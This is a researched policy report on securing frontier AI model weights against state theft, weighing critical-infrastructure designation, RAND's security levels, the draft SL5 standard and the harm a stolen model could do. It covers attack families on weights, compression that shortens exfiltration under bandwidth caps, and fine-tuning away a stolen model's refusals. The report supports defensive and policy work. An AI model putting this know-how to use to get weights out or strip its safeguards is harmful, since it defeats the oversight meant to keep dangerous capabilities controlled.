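# Should the security of frontier AI model weights be regulated like critical infrastructure?

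## Model weights, state-level theft and what "critical infrastructure" means

The weights of an artificial intelligence (AI) model are the numbers it learns in training, and they determine what the model can do. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. The stakes are highest for frontier models, which match or exceed the most capable models existing when they are built. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the leading American ones, and foreign intelligence services have obvious reasons to want them. Some policy groups now argue that the US government should treat AI as critical infrastructure, a legal category that includes the power grid and the water supply. The dispute is over who should be responsible for protecting the weights from foreign states, and whether the rules for critical infrastructure are a good template for that protection.

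### Why a copy is enough

A large language model, the kind behind chatbots and coding agents, converts text into numbers, passes them through many layers of arithmetic, and uses the result to predict the next fragment of a word, one fragment at a time. Engineers call the arrangement of the layers the architecture. The weights are the numbers the layers multiply their inputs by. They start out random, so the model produces gibberish, and training adjusts them repeatedly until the predictions improve. The weights of a frontier model fill terabytes of storage.

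*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a study by a nonprofit research organization that shaped most later discussion, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids this cost and, according to RAND, needs only the architecture and enough computing power to run the model. The architecture is hard to keep secret because many engineers have to know it, and a thief may be able to infer it from the structure of the weights anyway. RAND put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). At that price, a thief could generate more than 15 trillion tokens before spending what GPT-4 reportedly cost to train. These prices are old, but the weights are worth stealing because running a model costs so much less than training one.

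Customers normally use a frontier model through its developer's servers, where the developer can block requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. Those controls don't apply to a stolen copy. A thief can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a fairly small set of new examples, to weaken its learned tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) compare weights with the know-how behind them. Weights give a thief "immediate, deployable capability", while a stolen training method helps only someone with the chips, data and engineers to use it. But a good method can improve every later model, so they think some know-how may be worth more than any single set of weights. Know-how is also harder to guard because it sits in code, documents and people's heads, whereas weights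 are a large, discrete file that a company can keep on a few watched machines. A security rule is therefore easier to write for weights, though it would leave the know-how uncovered.

Nobody can undo a theft of weights. After a breach, a company can change a stolen password or cancel a stolen key, but it has no comparable way to disable a stolen model, which runs on the thief's own hardware and can be copied again at almost no cost. By 2024 RAND could cite one clear case, and a second more debatable one, of a leading model being "irreversibly leaked". The leaks involved a Meta language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Both show that a leaked model cannot be recalled, though neither is evidence of what a spy service can do. A theft can also go unnoticed, because the developer's own copy keeps working. Security for weights therefore has to rely mostly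 on prevention.

### Attackers and security levels

How much protection model weights need depends on the attacker. RAND sorted attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. It then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop the class with the same number.

| Class and level | Resources behind one operation | Example of an attacker | What the matching level promises |
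|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, SL1 | One person with limited skill, several days, up to $1,000 | A hobbyist hacker | Likely stops amateurs |
| OC2, SL2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets | Likely stops most opportunistic attacks |
| OC3, SL3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with access | A criminal hacking group, or a disgruntled employee | Likely stops criminal syndicates and insiders |
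| OC4, SL4 | About 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | A foreign intelligence agency on a routine operation | Likely stops most standard operations of leading cyber powers |
| OC5, SL5 | About 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with techniques years ahead of public knowledge | One of the few top-priority operations of the most capable states | Could plausibly claim to stop most such operations |

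The bottom two rows of the table, OC4 and OC5, cover state-level attackers. The difference matters for policy because the leading cyber powers can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year but reserve OC5 efforts for a handful of targets. The assurance of protection also becomes weaker further down the table, going from "likely" to "could plausibly claim". In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" and expected that reaching it would require help from the national security agencies, along with measures such as storing weights on networks with no outside connection.

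RAND based the scale on interviews with 32 experts, published evidence of past attacks, and workshops. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. A law that simply required "SL5" would therefore require security that specialists could not agree how to recognize. RAND described the levels as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and it left open which models need which level.

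### What the law calls critical infrastructure

Congress adopted the usual American definition of critical infrastructure shortly after the attacks of September 11, 2001. It covers systems and assets, physical or virtual, whose "incapacity or destruction" would have a "debilitating impact" on national security, the economy, public health or safety. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) traces this wording to counterterrorism worries at the time, when officials wanted to identify the assets whose loss would do the most harm to the country.

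Presidential directives divide the field into 16 sectors, including energy, financial services, water, chemicals, nuclear materials and information technology. Designation is the act of naming a sector and giving it a lead federal agency. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which coordinates the whole system from within the Department of Homeland Security (2021), proposed a test for adding new ones. It comes down to four criteria:

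1. The candidate is a coherent group of assets, systems or networks that serves a common function for the economy, government or society.
2. Disrupting it could do debilitating harm to security, the economy, public health or safety.
3. Existing rules and agencies do not fully address its risks.
4. The firms and agencies involved need a standing partnership beyond those they already have.

CISA's own list has five questions because it splits the first criterion in two. A candidate sector should meet every criterion, though CISA describes the exercise as deliberation and warns against treating it as a formula. The president makes the decision. CISA had suggested space and the bioeconomy as possible sectors, but President Biden added neither when he reissued the policy in April 2024 as National Security Memorandum 22, as Nextgov's *Critical infrastructure blueprint gets long-awaited update*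 (2024) reported.

Designating a sector as critical infrastructure does not by itself give the lead agency power to order companies to do anything. By statute, the agency assesses the sector's risks, shares information about threats, helps with incidents and recommends security measures. Binding rules come from other laws, and only some sectors have them. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, lists energy, water, nuclear power and transportation among those sectors, and banks answer to their own supervisors. Biden's memorandum told agencies to set minimum security requirements, but the law firm Freshfields points out that they could do so only under powers they already held.

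The chemical industry shows that designating a sector as critical infrastructure is separate from imposing mandatory security standards on it. CISA used to enforce such standards to keep terrorists from exploiting chemical facilities, but the legal authority for them lapsed in July 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but the Senate did not act. Chemicals are still a designated sector, and CISA now offers the plants advice.

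Membership in a sector does bring one legal duty. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 required CISA to write a rule making larger firms in the 16 sectors report serious cyberattacks. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024, and in February 2026 the Department of Homeland Security announced further public meetings on it.

Frontier laboratories may already fall within an existing critical infrastructure sector. The Congressional Research Service describes the information technology sector as including software developers and service providers, which on a plain reading covers a company that builds and sells AI models. In July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security introduced ANCHOR-CI to replace the partnership framework it had abolished the year before. Matt Hayden, a former department official quoted in CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical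 infrastructure sector*, says ANCHOR-CI lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors. If he is right, the government could bring in a laboratory without creating an AI sector.

### Whether stolen weights fit the definition

The legal definition is about things that stop working, such as a power grid in a blackout or a reservoir that has been poisoned. The theft of model weights does not fit it easily, because the owner's model keeps working for customers as before. The owner loses secrecy, which security specialists call confidentiality and distinguish from availability, the property lost in a blackout.

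A sector qualifies as critical infrastructure because its failure would be debilitating, but once it qualifies, the government can help protect it against other dangers too. Past policy has covered more than breakdown. A 2003 presidential directive covered efforts to "destroy, incapacitate, or exploit" infrastructure, and the lapsed chemical standards dealt with the danger that someone could steal material and use it to cause harm. So a president could designate AI as critical infrastructure because hospitals and banks depend on it, and the designation could also bring protection against theft.

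Preventing outages and preventing theft can require opposite measures. Much of current infrastructure policy aims at resilience, or keeping a service running when parts of it fail, and redundancy is a standard way to achieve it. But each extra copy of a model's weights gives attackers another target. RAND lists extra, less secure copies among the ways attackers succeed, recommends keeping weights on few machines, and at SL5 puts security firmly ahead of availability. Groups that approach AI from the infrastructure side tend to focus on outages. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026), for instance, argues for protecting data centers to preserve "continuity of compute". An agency that judged its success by uptime could meet its goals even if weights were stolen.

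RAND noted in 2024 that the US intelligence community had assessed that several foreign governments could penetrate and disrupt various kinds of American critical infrastructure. It concluded that the requirements and resources those sectors receive do not reliably keep foreign states out. Giving AI the same treatment would therefore not, by itself, bring it to SL4 or SL5, though the existing sectors might be worse off without the rules.

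### The proposal to designate AI, and an objection

The fullest case for designation is *The Invisible Backbone*, published in August 2026 by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The group asks the president to name AI as a critical infrastructure sector, defined broadly to include model development (weights included), data centers, the design and manufacture of AI chips, and the services that deliver models to users. Following CISA's test, it argues that AI is now used throughout government, defense, finance and software, and that many of those uses rely on a few underlying models, so one compromised model could cause problems in everything built on it. It also argues that no existing agency has authority broad enough to match. The group thinks this distinguishes AI from space, which officials saw as already spread across other sectors, and from the bioeconomy, whose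 risks they did not find distinctive enough.

Theft of weights is one of several threats cited in this case, along with poisoned training data, disrupted chip supplies and distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another's outputs. Most of the argument for calling AI critical rests on dependence and disruption. The group's argument about theft is instead that laboratories have good commercial reasons to protect themselves against competitors and criminals but lack the means to hold off states. That supports government help whether or not AI counts as a critical infrastructure sector.

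Designation would bring a lead agency, incident reporting, intelligence assessments shared with industry, and a list of the most important companies for priority attention. For enforceable standards, Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to set up a task force under CISA that would audit data centers and work out binding rules with the companies. Two former officials told CyberScoop they expected the leading laboratories to be designated critical infrastructure eventually, but they were less sure how the arrangement would work. Hayden predicted that agencies would fight over which one would lead, and Bob Kolasky, who once ran CISA's risk management center, said the existing 16 sectors are "all over the place" in how they function.

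Mercatus Center's *Critical Risks*, a policy brief from early 2024, raises a more basic objection, that "critical infrastructure" is too broad a category to regulate. The brief is about AI used inside infrastructure, but the point also applies to model weights. The government defined the sectors broadly to encourage firms to share information, and a broad definition does little harm for that purpose. But the official sectors include casinos, vanpools and perfume makers, and by CISA's own figures just three sectors account for more than half of the US economy. A rule covering all "critical infrastructure" would therefore give regulators no sense of priority, leave firms unsure whether it applied to them, and risk regulating nearly everyone. The brief recommends that Congress first settle on a much shorter list. There is some historical support for the worry, since a federal database of key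 assets grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006 and came to include petting zoos.

The objection is strong against an AI sector that runs from chip factories to chatbots, but much weaker against a rule about weights alone. Few companies train frontier models, and a statute could identify them by the models they hold, without referring to infrastructure sectors.

### Three possible answers

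If security is left to the laboratories, they may reasonably spend less on it than the public would want, because much of the harm from a theft would fall on other people. The case for leaving it to them is that they know their own systems, have valuable property to protect, and can change their defenses faster than an agency can write a rule.

A second is enforceable standards, under which a public authority sets requirements and can penalize a company that fails to meet them. This would hold even the least careful developer to a minimum level of security. It would guarantee little against an OC5 operation, which could defeat the security of a fully compliant company.

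The third divides the work between laboratories and government. The argument is that a private firm cannot match an intelligence service without help from another one. The government might supply threat intelligence, vet staff or test defenses. It would have to find the people and money to do so, and companies would have to give it access.

These answers can be combined. For example, Congress could require protection against criminals and insiders, roughly SL3, and let each laboratory choose its methods, while federal agencies did part of the work of reaching SL4 and SL5. Designation as critical infrastructure would provide some of the coordination this would need. The binding requirement would take a separate law, which Congress could pass with or without designation.

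## How a state could steal weights and what it takes to stop it

The weights of a frontier model sit on data center servers, which run other companies' software on other companies' chips and need people to maintain them. A foreign intelligence service can target the servers, the software, the chips or the people. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* lists 38 methods of attack, grouped into nine categories. Attackers have already used most of these methods against real targets. In most cases, a laboratory that fails to defend against just one method can lose its weights, however well it defends against the others.

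### The families of attack

Remote intrusion is the largest group. Four of the families, with 15 methods between them, cover running hostile software on a company's machines, using a stolen password, defeating the system that checks passwords, and finding a poorly protected copy of the data. These methods are common in computer crime, and they can begin far from the target. The break-in at LastPass, a company that stores people's passwords, started on an employee's personal computer, through a flaw whose fix had been available for more than two years. Another family contains attacks specific to AI, such as exploiting flaws in machine-learning software or training a second model on the first one's outputs. RAND's experts mostly agreed that they were very unsure how well these would work.

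A spy service can also bribe or threaten an employee, or get its own agent hired. Suppliers offer another route, because a laboratory has to trust the equipment, code and contractors it brings in. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 newsletter essay, unauthorized users reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model that April through access the company had given a contractor. Reaching a model is not the same as copying its weights, but the weak point in this case was outside the company.

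Other methods require a person or equipment near the machines or cables. Physical attacks range from planting a device to taking a building by force. Computers also leak information through their electromagnetic emissions and power use, so a skilled attacker may learn something about what a machine is doing without touching it. Security agencies call this problem, and the defenses against it, TEMPEST.

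### What states can do that criminals cannot

RAND asked its experts how likely a single operation using each method would be to succeed. The experts assumed the target was an average technology company with SL1 defenses, plus whatever specific defense the method is meant to defeat. An operation succeeded if it got the attacker closer to the weights, even if it didn't reach them. Scores run from 1 to 5, and each score covers a 20-percentage-point range of probability.

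Nine methods get the lowest score for every attacker up to criminal syndicates and insiders (OC3) and a higher score for at least one class of state operation. (RAND's own text counts eight.)

| Method | Criminals and insiders (OC3) | Routine state operation (OC4) | Top-priority state operation (OC5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting an agent hired | Up to 20% | 40–60% | Over 80% |
| Using leverage over the organization | Up to 20% | 40–60% | Over 80% |
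| Evading physical access controls | Up to 20% | 40–60% | Over 80% |
| Armed break-in | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% |
| Reading signals that leak from hardware | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 40–60% |
| Defeating physical protections on hardware | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 40–60% |
| Reconstructing weights through a model's normal interface | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 40–60% |
| Planting a deliberate weakness in a security product | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 20–40% |
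| Military takeover | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 20–40% |

At least some criminals or insiders have a fair chance with the other 29, though states are usually better at them. The experts gave criminals a 20 to 40 percent chance of drawing on a large stock of unknown software flaws, and a top-priority state operation more than 80 percent. For bribery, they gave criminals and routine state operations the same 60 to 80 percent. A state has little reason to use a rare technique when a bribe will work. A rule that required only SL3 would therefore still make a foreign intelligence service's work harder, even if it could not stop a determined one.

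These percentages may well understate the danger from states, because they describe one attempt and a leading cyber power can make many. If each attempt had a 30 percent chance and the attempts were independent, three of them would give about a 66 percent chance of at least one success. RAND also notes that most advanced attackers go undetected for years, and that many of the national security experts it interviewed said the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. On the other hand, the experts disagreed most about physical attacks, human spying, suppliers and leaking signals, which account for seven of the table's nine rows.

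The scores also date from 2024, and AI may have narrowed the gap between criminals and states since then. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and weights, Lisa Thiergart (2025) pointed out that someone had just used OpenAI's o3 model to find a previously unknown flaw in the core of the Linux operating system. Thiergart co-founded the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit trying to work out what protection against the strongest states would involve.

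### What the higher levels add

Under RAND's benchmarks, a laboratory at SL3 gives fewer people access to the weights, makes them work through software that makes the weights hard to copy, and runs a program to detect insider threats. It has two independent layers of security, so that a single failure doesn't expose the weights. At SL4 it needs four layers, because states stockpile flaws that defenders don't know about, and it moves critical protections from software to hardware. SL5 requires eight layers and, except where a model is serving users, a network with no outside connection.

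Isolating a network is not enough to keep a state out. The experts gave a top-priority state operation a 60 to 80 percent chance of getting into an isolated network, and a routine one a 20 to 40 percent chance. This is one reason SL5 involves so many overlapping measures, several of which would look excessive on their own.

### The draft SL5 standard

The most developed attempt to work out the engineering for SL5 is version 0.1 of the SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in March 2026. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) worked with about 100 specialists, including security engineers from frontier laboratories, government experts and data center companies. The draft is a set of additions to NIST SP 800-53, a widely used catalogue of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It covers only measures that take years to prepare.

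The task force assumes that the attacker is RAND's OC5, with about 1,000 experts and up to $1 billion, and that the defender is a laboratory close to automating AI research. At that point, Thiergart and colleagues argue, a model is worth more for the research it does inside the company than for what customers pay to use it. RAND had assumed that a commercial model must be available online, which makes it hard to isolate. Because the task force was designing for internal use, it could drop that assumption, but the resulting standard does not fit a public chatbot.

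In the draft, everything takes place on the SL5 Network, which has no external connections. The network can link several sites, including offices in a city, over encrypted lines. Each line passes through at least two encryption devices from different suppliers, in case one has a hidden flaw. The network contains Weight Enclaves, isolated areas that hold the protected models and the systems that need direct access to the weights, such as those for training and running a model. Each enclave must be in a single building.

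Only code that the laboratory has tested and cryptographically signed can run in an enclave. The signature lets a machine check that the code has not changed since it was approved. Researchers therefore cannot write and try out code there as they go, as they normally do in much of their research. They can do more of that in the wider SL5 Network. Experiments designed by AI models also run in that network, in confined environments away from the weights.

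The buildings follow the US government's rules for rooms that hold its most sensitive intelligence. They have continuous walls, floors and ceilings, generally no windows, double-door entrances that let people through one at a time, and no wireless devices. Shielding blocks stray radio signals. The racks that hold the protected models need a second layer of shielding that reduces signal power by 100 decibels, a factor of 10 billion. At least two authorized people must be present at all times.

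Staff fall into five sensitivity levels. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modeled on the one for government security clearances, and people at the top two levels and their references are also interviewed. The company repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Only people at the highest level may enter the secure areas without an escort. But a company cannot search the records that a government can, and the task force doubts that private vetting will be enough without official help.

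Some of the necessary chips are not on the market. AI chips normally sit in a host computer that feeds them data and instructions. Thiergart and colleagues want the chip to protect the weights even if an attacker controls the host or physically tampers with the hardware. It would decrypt data only inside itself, block the host from accessing its memory, and refuse to run unsigned code. Nvidia's Blackwell chips have some of these protections, but their memory isolation and code checks depend on the host's processor, and Nvidia does not claim that the commercial versions resist physical attack. Current chips also cannot stop someone from combining individually permitted operations into a sequence that leaks data, though a 2024 research design addresses part of this problem. Designers must add such features before manufacturing begins, so laboratories must ask for them years ahead.

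### The limit on outgoing data

The draft also requires hardware that physically limits how fast data can leave an enclave. The limit relies on the weights being much larger than anything the laboratory needs to send out. It is supposed to work even if nobody notices an intruder, whereas other defenses depend on noticing or blocking one.

A model with one trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Copying it out takes about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, a common speed inside data centers, and about 185 days at 1 megabit per second. Both times are the thief's best case, because they assume the theft uses the whole connection continuously and leaves no room for legitimate work.

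Compressing the weights first would let a thief steal them faster. Stored at half a byte per parameter, the same model would take about 46 days to leave at the slower rate. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found that a small model could be compressed about 16-fold with little loss of performance. The same ratio would cut the original 185 days to about 12. A laboratory that bases its limit on the size of the original file could therefore set it too high by a factor of ten or more. It could lower the limit, but each reduction also slows legitimate use of the model.

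How much an output limit disrupts normal use depends on what the model is for. One megabit per second is roughly 20,000 words of English a second, which is plenty for a research team reading a model's conclusions but far too little for a company that serves hundreds of millions of customers or generates video. RAND recorded a heated debate in which some experts thought output limits extremely useful and nearly painless, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to normal use. Some of that disagreement may come from picturing different uses.

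The limit does not stop someone from carrying out a disk. Two terabytes fits on one portable drive, and Brown and colleagues assume that the thief has no physical access. The draft addresses this risk with escorts, paired staff and controlled entrances. But it also requires laboratories to use encrypted disks for any large transfer between enclaves, so disks holding weights might routinely leave secure buildings. Their safety would then depend on both the couriers and whoever holds the encryption keys.

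A cap on the data leaving one enclave also doesn't help if a less secure copy of the weights exists elsewhere. It doesn't protect small secrets either, and Thiergart observes that a valuable training method may be only a couple of lines of code, which would pass quickly through even the slowest connection. Nor does a cap prevent sabotage, because an attacker can sabotage a model without taking anything out.

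### Why 2028 or 2029, and what remains open

The task force wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The draft cites OpenAI's announcement that it expects to have automated researchers by 2028, and a January 2026 statement by Anthropic's chief executive that AI might be one to two years from building its own successors. Shielded buildings and new chips take years, so work on them has to start well before anyone is sure they are needed. MATS, an AI safety research program, reports that Thiergart's team is now prototyping mock SL5 data centers in coordination with frontier laboratories. If the Anthropic forecast is right, though, laboratories could need SL5 in 2027, before any full facility is ready.

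Thiergart and colleagues say they have not solved several problems, and apart from vetting they single out two. The first is how to reliably detect training data or other inputs that an attacker has doctored to corrupt a model. Current methods fail against sophisticated attackers, so the draft proposes quarantining outside data and funding research. The second is whether encrypted long-distance connections can withstand attacks by the strongest states. If they can't, laboratories may be unable to train one model across several sites, because the sites would have to exchange their results on disks.

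Other gaps matter more to a regulator. The draft gives no figure for the bandwidth limit, so each laboratory would set its own according to the size of its model and the attacker it wants to stop. It also leaves open how much shielding the racks need and whether an enclave should be a rack, a room or a building. A company's own security chief would certify its facilities, and the task force asks whether that gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. The task force also has not worked out how to screen foreign staff to an equivalent standard, or how much employee monitoring is feasible in states with strict privacy laws, such as California and Illinois. An inspector could check today whether a building has the right doors, but not whether its data limit is low enough. The draft is a plan for engineers, and turning it into an enforceable rule would take much more work.

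### Where laboratories stand now

Available estimates put most frontier laboratories around SL2 or SL3. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, that a few might be starting on SL4 measures, and that some were much further behind. She was in regular contact with the companies, but this was her personal judgment, and she noted that none of it was publicly stated. About a year later, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the leading companies at roughly SL3. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, an undated post on an effective altruism forum, gives a range of SL2 to SL3.

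*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a post by an outside analyst, finds Google DeepMind's claim to have reached SL2 entirely credible, though the company offered no evidence for it. The analyst guesses that OpenAI is slightly above SL2. Both judgments rest on the very little that the companies have published.

None of these figures comes from a published audit, and they may not be independent of one another, since the same small community produces and reads them. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) drew on a broader base of more than 100 interviews, including some with laboratory executives and former state hackers, and reported "severe vulnerabilities" in the security of frontier AI. We can be fairly confident that laboratories fall well short of SL5, but much less confident about whether a given company is at SL2 or SL3. A regulator would have to settle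 that first, because a requirement for SL3 might demand almost nothing of one company and a large overhaul of another.

### What closing the gap would cost

*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, the RAND study's lead author, gives the main published cost estimate for SL5. According to the paper, no existing facility could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against a top-priority state operation, and building full-scale ones would take "tens of billions in funding". The government would own the sites and run them with private partners, much as the Department of Energy does with its national laboratories. Smaller pilot sites, which would run models but not train them, would come first. The estimate has no breakdown, and a large AI data center is expensive even with ordinary security, so the figure does not show how much of the cost is due to SL5.

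According to RAND, SL4 requires larger sacrifices of productivity than any lower level, because engineers must cut the system down until the security team can inspect and test everything that remains, often by hand. Experts disagreed in particular about how many people should have access to the weights. Some thought the number had to fall to the low tens, and others thought such a cut unnecessary or impossible. Better software for working with the weights could ease the problem, because researchers can do many tasks without being able to copy them.

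Time is also a constraint. The Effective Altruism Forum post suggests that SL5 might need five years of research and development. Thiergart, speaking in 2025, thought the work had to happen within one to two years and that the field was already about three years late.

Adopting the methods of secret government programs would be quicker to plan but would burden the companies. Thiergart thinks that strictly separating information between teams would reduce AI companies' productivity too much, that government clearances take too long, and that laboratories cannot replace the many foreign citizens on their technical staff. Most engineers also don't want to move to a data center in the desert, which helps explain why the draft standard allows secure offices in cities. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security to conflict even more with productivity at companies that want to protect their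 know-how as well as their weights. At the top two levels, their measures include separate shielded workplaces and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication.

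## What a thief would gain, and how much harm would follow

Shielded buildings and slower research are justified only if a theft of weights would do serious damage. Past thefts offer little help in judging that, because no public report appears to show that any state has taken the weights of a frontier model.

### The public record

The best-documented theft of AI secrets involved know-how. Linwei Ding, a software engineer, joined Google in 2019 and began stealing from it in 2022, while an early-stage Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him. Prosecutors said he took information about the hardware and the software platform that Google's data centers use to train large models (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Such material could help a company build a training system, but the company would still have to train a model.

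A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions because the evidence did not show that Ding intended or knew that the thefts would benefit the Chinese government. He upheld the trade secret convictions, which carried up to ten years in prison per count, although he described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one year minus a day in prison, two years of supervised release, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade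 secrets*. Ding is appealing. After the sentencing, the government imposed sanctions, which Hess (2026) reported in October in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*.

Ding was an insider with access, which makes him an OC3 attacker on RAND's scale. His case shows that even a clumsy insider can take thousands of confidential pages from one of the world's richest technology companies, but it isn't evidence of what an intelligence service could do.

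The other known incidents do not involve a state taking weights either. The Meta and Mistral leaks came to light because copies of the models circulated openly, whereas a spy service would have strong reason to keep its copy secret. In the Mythos Preview incident, outsiders reportedly gained access to the model but not to its weights.

The lack of a known theft is weak evidence that none has happened. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security reviews that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. But in its own risk report in August, Anthropic had described state attackers who combine previously unknown software flaws as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. A company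 that does not expect to stop such an attack may also fail to detect it.

### The case for grave harm

For a state, stealing a model can be much cheaper than training one. RAND estimates that a routine state operation costs up to $10 million, about an eighth of the reported cost of training GPT-4. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, written in early 2025, the policy researcher Miles Brundage expected training runs soon to cost more than Stuxnet, the sabotage of Iran's uranium enrichment plant, which reportedly cost around $1 billion. RAND's upper limit for a top-priority operation is also $1 billion. The more developers spend on training, the more a state can justify spending on theft. But the thief's saving alone mainly harms the United States commercially and strategically. The public would suffer grave harm only if the thief could also do something dangerous with the model.

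Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, give some idea of how well safeguards survive once the developer loses control. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that users can remove these models' guardrails. The UK government's AI Security Institute says the resulting risk of misuse is persistent and irreversible when such a model has dangerous capabilities. The same would apply to a stolen model, except that the thief might be the only outsider with a copy.

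The best public evidence of what the newest models can do comes from cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two new attacks that Mythos Preview found mostly on its own. The first was on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures that had survived two years of expert review. The attack cut the expected work of recovering a secret key for the smallest version from 2<sup>64</sup> steps to 2<sup>38</sup>, a factor of about 67 million. The second made the best known attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, 200 to 800 times faster. Neither result threatens any system in use, since nobody has deployed HAWK and the full version of AES remains unbroken. But the person guiding the HAWK work was not an expert in that branch of cryptography, and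 the model took about 60 hours.

Later findings did concern systems in use. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so a software fix cannot simply remove them. The companies say there is no immediate threat to the public and that the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics, are unaffected. They told the US government about the weaknesses and are not publishing their methods. They have restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and begun adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop such attacks.

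Those precautions work only if the companies keep control of the models. A state that stole one could train away its refusals and use it to search for the same weaknesses in secret. Knowing that there was something to find would also give the state a head start. In the AES work, Claude ended early runs by reporting that such a well-studied cipher had nothing easy left to discover, and it made progress only after a researcher told it to look for new ideas. The joint statement does not name the affected algorithms, so outsiders cannot tell how much a thief would gain. Still, the statement is the clearest evidence so far that the theft of a model can be dangerous even before any customer has used it.

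### How long the advantage would last

The strongest reason to expect limited harm is that other developers catch up quickly. If an equally capable model will soon be free to download, a theft brings the danger forward by a few months. Researchers have estimated how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier. *Open-weight models* collects several estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. AISI has estimated the lag in hacking ability, and *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 standard tests.

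| Estimate | What it measures | How far open-weight models trail |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Overall ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall ability since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking ability | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking ability | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, undated | Tests with public questions | 4 to 6 months |
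| *How far behind are open models?*, undated | Tests with private questions | 8 to 10 months |

The gap is wider on private tests, perhaps because developers can tune their models to questions they have seen. If so, the private figures are the better guide to real ability. The estimates use different methods, so the two for hacking do not show that the gap grew between the summer and October. The gap is probably between four and ten months.

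Open-weight models can already do some damage. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the fixes. Securing the weights of a closed model that can do no more than GLM-5.3 would do little to prevent this kind of misuse.

For a model that is well ahead, a few months can matter a great deal. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can act before others have similar abilities without the same safeguards. A theft would end that period immediately, at least for defense against the state that had the copy. The cryptographic weaknesses show why defenders need this time. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to need several years to move their systems to the new standards and now plan to finish in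 the first half of 2027. Even on that schedule, the work could take about as long as the lag in hacking ability, and organizations with fewer engineers will probably need longer.

The published figures also understate the lead of the models that most need protection, because they compare open-weight models only with closed models that outsiders can test. An unreleased model may be months ahead of any of those.

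A stolen copy would lose its edge as newer models appeared. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' study of AI know-how cites an estimate that from 2012 to 2023 the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. Developers have also been using about five times more computing power each year. These trends would leave a stolen model well behind the frontier within a year or so, but they wouldn't undo what the thief had already done with it. Intelligence services can store encrypted messages now and read them once they can break the encryption, and Faisal reports that, according to the National Security Agency, adversaries are already collecting such data. A model good enough to do AI research could also help the thief build its successor.

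A state with strong laboratories might reach the same abilities without stealing anything. Two companies found the cryptographic weaknesses separately, which suggests that the discovery did not depend on one company's secret. They warn in their statement that "American labs are not the only research labs". In that case, weight security would delay a rival but not stop it, and the benefit would depend on whether defenders used the time.

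### Whether the thief could run it

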